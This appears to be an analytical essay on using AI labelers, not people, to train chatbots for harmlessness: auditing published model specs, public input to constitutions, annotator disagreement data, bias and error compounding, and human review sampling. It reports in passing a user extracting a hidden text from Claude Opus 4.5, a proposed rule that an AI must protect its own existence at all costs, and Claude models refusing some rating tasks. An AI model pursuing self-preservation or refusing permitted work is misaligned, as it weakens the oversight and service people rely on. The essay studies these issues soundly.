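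People who relied on the 2023 constitution to understand Claude Opus 4.5 were missing a text that had shaped it. They learned of it only because one user extracted it and an employee confirmed it was real. Outsiders can't count on either happening again. Without the confirmation, they could not have known whether the model had recalled the text accurately or made some of it up.

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) covers the main Claude models available to the public, but the company acknowledges that some models for specialized uses do not fully fit it. Customers who use one of those models might therefore find that the document does not accurately describe it.

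Outsiders can compare a model's behavior with the published text, as Zhang and colleagues did with OpenAI's models. But when an answer violates the Spec, the cause is hard to identify. OpenAI might have trained the model on a different text, the training might have failed, or the judge might have misread the Spec. Both companies warn that their models do not always follow the published documents, so a single bad answer is weak evidence of what text the developer used.

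To check the text itself, an outside auditor would need the prompts given to the labeler, a sample of the resulting labels and evidence that the developer trained the model on them. Publishing all of this could help people get around a model's safeguards, but a developer could show it to an auditor in confidence.

### Broad values are harder to check

Broad values may help a model handle unfamiliar situations, but outsiders find it harder to tell whether a model has followed them. A reader can easily test Sparrow's ban on claiming to have feelings by looking for such a claim. Under OpenAI's value of care, a model should attend to the circumstances of the people affected, follow relevant norms and do reliable work. Two readers could agree on what a chatbot wrote but disagree on whether it had taken enough care.

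He et al. point out that legal systems face the same choice between precise rules and flexible standards. Standards work in law partly because appeals courts correct bad readings and earlier decisions limit later ones. An AI labeler's verdicts usually have neither safeguard. If the labeler interprets "care" differently in two batches of data, both sets of labels may enter training without anyone noticing.

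Zhang and colleagues found signs of this problem in the Model Spec even before OpenAI reorganized it around values. On some requests, models gave very different answers and the judges accepted all of them, so the Spec gave little guidance about which was best. All five OpenAI models failed the test on 1.1% of a random sample of requests and on 5.1% of the requests where those models differed most. When five quite different answers all fail, the Spec may contain a contradiction that leaves no acceptable answer.

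Worked examples can make a value easier to check. In one example from the October 2026 Spec, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer reports what both supporters and critics think, while the bad one slants the news to suit the user. Anyone with access to the model can try the same conversation. But thezvi complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases, where the five values often conflict.

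Absolute rules are easier to check than flexible guidance, which is one reason to keep them for the gravest harms. A reader can test whether Claude helps with a biological weapon more easily than whether it has good values. A developer can set absolute rules in a few areas and give flexible guidance in the rest, but readers will learn much less about how the model will behave where the guidance is flexible.

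### Who writes the principles

The *Constitutional AI* researchers wanted a larger group of people to redevelop the principles and adapt them to the places where developers would use the models. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project later tried this with members of the public in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI.

He and colleagues describe a process in which about 1,000 American adults used Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on each other's. Participants submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organizers grouped participants with similar opinions and kept statements that reached a set level of agreement within the groups. They then reworded these statements as instructions for choosing between two responses, so an AI labeler could use them.

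The resulting principles had public support, but some were vague or conflicted with others. One was to choose the "most worthwhile" response, which gives a labeler very little guidance. Another was to choose the response that was as helpful as possible to the user, which can conflict with rules about safety. Participants had also proposed that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and that developers should not train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The organizers removed some such contradictions, but not all.

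Other proposals looked unserious or dangerous, such as a rule that an AI must protect its own existence at all costs. Somebody had to decide which to exclude, and He and colleagues argue that the process had no good way to distinguish bad-faith proposals from unpopular but legitimate ones.

Participants also cast only about 38 votes each on average, covering around 3% of the statements. If the votes had been divided evenly, each statement would have received about 35, with fewer from each opinion group. That is enough to find statements almost everyone likes, but not to measure support precisely. The organizers had further influence when they turned statements into labeling instructions, since a small change in wording can change which answer is chosen.

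For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with the Model Spec, which it had already written. It found that they largely agreed with the document, and it changed some parts where they did not. Starting from an existing document is easier than drafting one from scratch, but OpenAI had already chosen the subjects, and it decided which objections to accept.

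Anthropic's employees still led the writing of the 2026 constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people as authors along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and acknowledges feedback from external reviewers. Publishing the document lets anyone criticize it, but Anthropic decides whether to change it.

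## What is lost when people stop labeling

Human annotators give a developer more than labels. They disagree with one another, sometimes for reasons a developer ought to know about. They read what the chatbot writes, and they can question a rule or object to a task. An AI labeler does much less of this unless a developer arranges for it. But developers had already wasted many of these benefits when people did the labeling, by relying on small groups of annotators, taking majority votes and outsourcing the work.

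### Disagreement about harm between groups

Most labeling projects collect three to five ratings of each conversation, too few to show whether groups of raters judge it differently. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had the same 104 American raters judge each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The raters came from several age and ethnic groups. Each answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political views and breaches of company policy, and a "yes" to any of them made the rating "unsafe."

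About a third of the 36,400 ratings were "unsafe," just over 60% were "safe," and the rest were "unsure." Raters often disagreed with members of their own ethnic group. Latine raters agreed with each other most on one measure, and white raters did on two others. Each of the 990 conversations in a second set has 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States, so researchers can compare the two countries.

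*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected 8,011 conversations between 21 models and 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. The researchers encouraged participants to raise controversial subjects and matters close to their own values, and participants scored the models' answers. The researchers ranked the models by these scores and found that the ranking changed with the participants' location. Mistral 7B, a small open model, gained seven places among people in Africa, while Llama 7B lost seven in Asia. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since the researchers found that rankings from only 100 people were noisy. The scores also reflect overall preference, so they are indirect evidence about harm.

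Researchers simulated one group choosing a model for everyone by having 100 of the American participants at a time pick the model they rated highest, then measuring how well it suited others. Groups of 100 white participants picked models that suited the whole population slightly better than the choices of representative groups did, but suited non-white participants worse. A developer that checked only the average would have missed this. Even the most popular model came first only 45% of the time when participants saw its answer beside three others, compared with 25% by chance.

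*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) examined why people disagree about what is harmful. In the study, 100 Americans rated the same 150 prompts, most of them borderline, such as a question about what academic studies say on methods of self-harm. People who had seen more abuse online or used social media more tended to give higher harm ratings. Men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. Political differences were larger among people who had experienced online abuse.

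Annotators' background traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% including combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as a danger to children, explained 27%. A developer therefore can't capture the range of opinion by hiring one annotator from each group, because two people with the same background may still judge a request very differently.

### How human labeling hid disagreement

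If 35% of people would call an answer harmful and a developer takes the majority vote of five randomly chosen annotators, the label will be "harmful" about 24% of the time and "harmless" the rest, and neither label records that about a third of people would object.

Anthropic's method in 2022 kept slightly more information, because different people labeled similar pairs of answers and Anthropic didn't combine their labels by majority vote. If 65% of annotators prefer one kind of answer to another, the preference model can learn to give that kind a 65% chance of winning. But training then pushes the chatbot toward higher scores, so it learns to give the kind of answer the 65% preferred, and the other 35% have little influence on what it writes.

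An AI labeler can also produce a label of 65%, but that number is the probability the labeler assigns to an answer, which may not match the share of people who would choose it. A labeler might assign 99% to one answer even when the public is evenly split.

The annotators AI replaced were a narrow group. Anthropic recruited them only in the United States, and a few dozen people did most of the work, so replacing them with AI lost little diversity. The larger loss is what human labeling could have provided if developers had paid for broader groups and kept each person's ratings.

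Some disagreement between annotators isn't worth keeping. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish real differences in values from answers by people who have no opinion, opinions made up on the spot, and different readings of the question. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently, so asking them again wouldn't reveal the problem. In that case, the developer should write a clearer question rather than treat the two answers as rival values. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from rater error in their data.

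### Whose judgments an AI labeler matches

How often AI labels match human ones in a study depends on which people the researchers asked. Google compared PaLM 2 with Anthropic's American annotators, and Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4 with university students. A high match with students is weak evidence that the labels would match those of older people or people in another country.

Li and colleagues came closer to testing this in PluriHarms. They gave GPT-4.1 the ratings for 100 prompts and had it predict how each person would rate the other 50. The table shows how far the predictions were from people's actual ratings on the 100-point scale.

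| What GPT-4.1 received | Average error |
|---|---|
| No ratings | 26.3 points |
| The average ratings of all annotators | 25.4 points |
| The person's own ratings | 19.6 points |

Random guesses would have been off by 38.6 points. Giving the model average ratings barely improved its predictions, but giving it a person's own ratings reduced the error by almost a quarter. Much of the model's error therefore came from differences between individuals that no single set of labels could express. The comparison does not show which groups the model matched best when it was given no ratings.

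Yes-or-no verdicts captured people's views even less well. WildGuard, a model built to classify prompts as safe or harmful, was off by 40.3 points when the researchers used its verdicts, slightly worse than guessing. When they used its probabilities instead, the error fell to 36.4 points. A verdict can agree with the majority and still be far from the opinion of someone who considers a request mildly risky.

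A developer could use these results to preserve human disagreement in AI labels by prompting a model to imitate many different people and recording how their predicted ratings vary. But the best predictions required 100 real ratings from each person, so people would still have to do some labeling. An average error of almost 20 points is also too large for the imitations to replace real people's ratings.

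### Biases that pass from the labeler to the chatbot

Lee and colleagues warn that an AI labeler's biases can pass into its labels, and that a chatbot trained on those labels may amplify the biases. If the labeler underrates the danger of bad medical advice, for example, the preference model learns to do the same, and the chatbot earns a higher reward for giving it. The researchers urge "extreme caution" in medicine, law and employment, where a model's mistakes can do people serious harm.

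Human labels pass on faults too, though perhaps different ones. Lee and colleagues read summaries from their two trained chatbots and noticed that the one trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author. The one trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with a stock question that was not in the original post. These were only impressions from reading, and raters who compared 70 examples blind found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

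An AI labeler might favor answers written by itself or a related model. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, GPT-4o mini rated all of its own answers about regulated fields safe. Command-A, a model from another company, rated nearly all of the same answers safe, so leniency could explain both results. To distinguish favoritism from leniency, researchers would need each judge to rate its own answers and other models' answers of equal quality, with people's ratings as a reference.

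This kind of favoritism may matter less in training than it seems. Suppose a labeler adds half a point to any answer written by its own model family. In the usual form of RLAIF, both answers in a pair come from the same chatbot, so the bonus doesn't affect which one the labeler prefers. It can affect the result when the answers come from different models, as when a developer compares its new chatbot with a competitor's or trains on a dataset collected from several chatbots.

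Tastes that an AI labeler shares with a chatbot can bias its labels even when the same chatbot wrote both replies. Pasch found that GPT-4o penalized refusals on ethical grounds much less than users did. If a chatbot sometimes lectures and sometimes answers, a labeler with that taste will pick the lecture more often than users would. A labeler and a chatbot trained on similar text may also lack the same knowledge, so neither will recognize a dangerous answer that depends on it.

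In Google's test of direct RLAIF, a model became more helpful even though it judged its own answers. This is only indirect evidence about harmlessness, where missing knowledge can do more damage than poor style.

### When errors could grow from one generation to the next

Developers may use one generation of models to label data for the next, which later becomes a labeler itself. Whether errors grow depends on how much of the old error each new labeler keeps. As a simplified example, let $b_t$ be the percentage of harmful answers that labeler $t$ wrongly passes. Each new labeler keeps a fraction $k$ of its predecessor's error rate and adds $e$ percentage points of its own:

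$$b_{t+1} = k\,b_t + e$$

Suppose the first labeler mistakes 2% of harmful answers for harmless ones, and each new generation adds 2 points of error ($e$). If outside checks remove half of the old error each time, $k$ is 0.5 and the error rate rises to 3%, then 3.5%, and levels off at 4%. If nothing removes the old error, $k$ is 1 and the rate rises by 2 points every generation. If training increases the old error by a fifth, $k$ is 1.2 and the rate exceeds 10% in the fourth generation.

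The published experiments by Anthropic and Google can't show which case is realistic, because each kept its labeler unchanged throughout training. A developer could measure the growth by testing every new labeler on a fixed set of answers that people have labeled.

People who see an AI's labels may not judge independently of them. Beck and colleagues describe a cycle in which people review AI suggestions, and the reviewed data then trains the next models. They also cite research from 2024 in which interacting with biased AI amplified people's own biases. Human labels from annotators who saw the AI's label first are a poor check on whether errors are growing.

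### What people notice while they label

*Constitutional AI* acknowledges that its method could make it easier to release models no person has thoroughly observed. It also says that automating supervision means further automating, "and quite possibly obscuring," decisions. Its long-term aim is to make human supervision as effective as possible.

An observant annotator can find gaps in the labeling instructions. In early March 2022, according to Time, a worker on the Sama contract was labeling an explicit story in which a character did not consent at first but later began to reciprocate. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The instructions evidently didn't settle the question, which she had noticed by reading the whole passage.

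A labeling program with no place for questions would have recorded one answer or the other. The developer would have received a label with no sign of the worker's doubt, and the gap in the policy would have remained. The worker's question was useful only if somebody at OpenAI read it and revised the rule, but the documents Time saw contain no reply from OpenAI, which declined to comment.

Anthropic changed its harmlessness question partly because some workers found the original confusing. It was in daily contact with its regular annotators, whereas people on piece rates without such contact have much less chance to report what they see.

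A developer can get some of this from an AI labeler. The developer can tell the labeler to flag cases the rules do not cover, or collect the pairs on which the labeler's probability is close to 50%. OpenAI's 2023 method for content moderation compared GPT-4's labels with experts' labels to find ambiguous wording in the rules. These methods work best for gaps the developer expects, and a labeler that confidently misreads a new kind of story gives no sign of the error.

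The measurements developers usually rely on can also look good when the labels are bad. Wu used the preference models trained on partly reversed labels to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. With half of the labels reversed at random, the data contained no information about which answer was better, and the preference model's picks were no better than random. But the score it gave its pick rose with the number of answers, so a developer watching only that score would have seen steady improvement. The faulty model relied more on length, with the correlation between an answer's length and its score rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39.

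Wu also cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-generated ratings. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by reading the data months after its release. The AI labeler may have judged those answers well, but nobody had checked what the program recorded.

Human labelers may not catch such errors. People missed most of the swapped answers in Wu's choice-blindness experiment. An annotator who reads hundreds of answers quickly may overlook a pattern that a researcher would see in an afternoon. Developers lose the most when they stop using human labels and assign no one else to read the answers.

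### Who answers for a wrong label

When a person labels something incorrectly, a developer can in principle find out who did it and ask why. An AI labeler can't take responsibility for a mistake, so responsibility falls on whoever chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided to trust its output.

Accountability could be clearer when a developer runs its own AI labeler than it was under outsourcing, because the developer has no contractor to blame. OpenAI left pay and counseling to its contractor Sama, and it doesn't name its outsourcing firms. After the dispute over illegal images, Sama said the employees who dealt with OpenAI had not vetted the request properly, and it dismissed them.

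Responsibility for a label can become unclear when a developer uses another company's model to produce it. The developer wrote the prompt, but the other company trained the model and may change it. Lee and colleagues note that others may be unable to reproduce their results exactly, because the PaLM 2 models available through Google Cloud can change. To investigate a wrong label later, a developer needs to have kept a record of the prompt, the exact model version and the output.

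Workers also knew things their clients did not, such as what the counseling at Sama was like in practice, and they could raise objections. Sama said its East Africa team raised concerns with executives as soon as OpenAI's instructions for the image project mentioned illegal categories, and that the company then ended the project. The team was collecting images, not labeling for harmlessness, but the case shows that workers can stop a project their employer should not have accepted.

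AI models sometimes refuse work too. In the PluriHarms tests, Claude Opus 4 refused 14.9% of the rating requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 11.3%. But a developer can switch to another model, and GPT-4.1 refused none of the same requests. Executives, unions and reporters also don't hear about a model's refusal unless a person tells them.

Human annotators can sometimes tell outsiders about their work. Time's investigation, for example, depended partly on workers who were willing to talk. When an AI does the labeling, the only record may be one that the developer controls. The loss is smaller than it might be because non-disclosure agreements already keep many annotators quiet. An outside auditor with access to the developer's record could see more than any single worker did.

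### Mixing human and AI labels

Adding AI labels to human ones does not always improve a chatbot. Lee and colleagues tested the combination on summaries of Reddit posts. They used PaLM 2 to label pairs of summaries from the same collection that people had labeled, then trained one preference model on both sets of labels. People preferred the resulting chatbot's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a chatbot trained on human labels alone. That difference is too small to rule out chance, and raters who compared the two chatbots directly liked them equally.

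This result is less discouraging than it sounds. AI and human labels covered the same sort of material and had worked about equally well separately, so the experiment gave people no special role. It also tested summaries, where there is less reason than in harmlessness labeling to expect human annotators to notice something an AI would miss.

Lee and colleagues suggested two other arrangements but tested neither. A developer could train first on AI labels, then collect human judgments of the improved chatbot's answers, so that people would spend their time on the remaining mistakes instead of obvious failures. Alternatively, a developer could collect far more AI labels than human ones, since AI labels are much cheaper.

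### Sending uncertain pairs to people

A developer can also divide the work by difficulty, with the AI labeling the pairs on which it is confident and consistent and people labeling the rest. Wu found that labels on close pairs had more influence on the preference model than labels on clear ones. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs changed the model's choice on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the clearest 30%. Human labels are therefore most valuable on close pairs, if people label those pairs more accurately than the AI does.

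But one person's label may not be much better than an AI's on the pairs where AI models are least consistent, since people also disagreed most on those pairs in Zhou and colleagues' study. It would be better to have several people label each of these pairs and to record how they split. Sending a tenth of the 182,831 comparisons in *Constitutional AI* to three people each would cost about $37,000 at Google's 2023 price of $0.67 per label, compared with $122,000 for one human label on every pair.

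If people review only the labels an AI assigns with low confidence, they miss its confident errors. For example, a labeler that confidently marks a dangerous drug combination as harmless will never send it to a person. A developer therefore also needs people to check some of the confident labels.

### Checking a random sample

The size of the sample determines which errors people have a chance to see. If a share $f$ of the labels contains a certain kind of error, the chance that a random sample of $n$ labels contains none of them is:

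$$P(\text{none}) = (1 - f)^n$$

If one label in 1,000 had the error, Anthropic's dataset would contain about 183 such labels. A sample of 1,000 labels would miss all of them 37% of the time. A sample of 3,000 would miss all of them 5% of the time and cost about $2,000 at Google's price.

People also have to recognize the error, and Beck and colleagues found that how often they do depends on the type of error. In the study's emissions task, participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like spelling mistakes or misread digits, about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of the errors that could be found only by understanding the rules for reporting emissions.

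If reviewers of harmlessness labels also caught only 31% of errors, the developer would need a sample of about 9,700 to have the same 95% chance of finding the one-in-1,000 error. That would cost around $6,500, still a small fraction of the cost of labeling everything by hand. The 31% comes from a different task, so it only illustrates how quickly the required sample grows when reviewers miss errors.

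A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants did not make them meaningfully more careful. Their attitude to AI mattered more. Skeptics caught more errors, while people who favored automation accepted more wrong figures. Participants recruited without a survey of their attitudes performed like the people who favored AI, so a developer that hires reviewers in the usual way may get people who trust the AI too much. One remedy is to have reviewers label the sample before they see the AI's verdict, so that they can't simply accept it.

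Tests of the labeler also need updating as models improve. Anthropic's researchers had written 221 pairs of answers to test whether a model could recognize the better one. When models began to get well over 90% right, the researchers wrote 217 harder pairs, mostly about subtle harms. In some of these, an evasive answer was the wrong choice. Writing such pairs takes more judgment than labeling ordinary ones and is a good use of people who know where current models fail.

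### Experts in high-risk fields

Lee and colleagues recommend treating labels from human experts trained to follow strict policies as the standard in medicine, law and employment, though they did not test expert labels. Ordinary participants caught few of the conceptual errors in emissions tables, which supports the recommendation, since reviewers who don't know a field's rules can't tell when an answer breaks them.

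Safety specialists at the company also labeled the 350 conversations in the DICES data, with one expert making each judgment and a group of five verifying it. Their labels differed from the public raters' majority label on 34% of the conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the public majority said "safe" on 30% of the conversations, while the reverse was true on only 4%.

Whether the experts were right depends on the kind of harm. They write the company's guidelines for raters, so they know its policy better than the public does. On a factual question, such as whether a dose of medicine is dangerous, their training is valuable and a vote of 100 untrained people is a poor replacement. But the guidelines also covered politics and endorsing brands. When most people see nothing wrong with an answer that breaks one of these rules, the rule may be one that the company's users don't want. Replacing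 the public raters with experts, or with an AI labeler that follows the experts' policy, would remove the evidence of this disagreement.

A developer could afford expert labels by reserving them for medical and legal answers, where the AI labeler's mistakes do the most damage. At the earlier estimate of $4 to $14 per label, 3,000 expert labels would cost between $12,000 and $42,000. A broad group of ordinary people could label answers to questions about offense and fairness, where expertise is less decisive.
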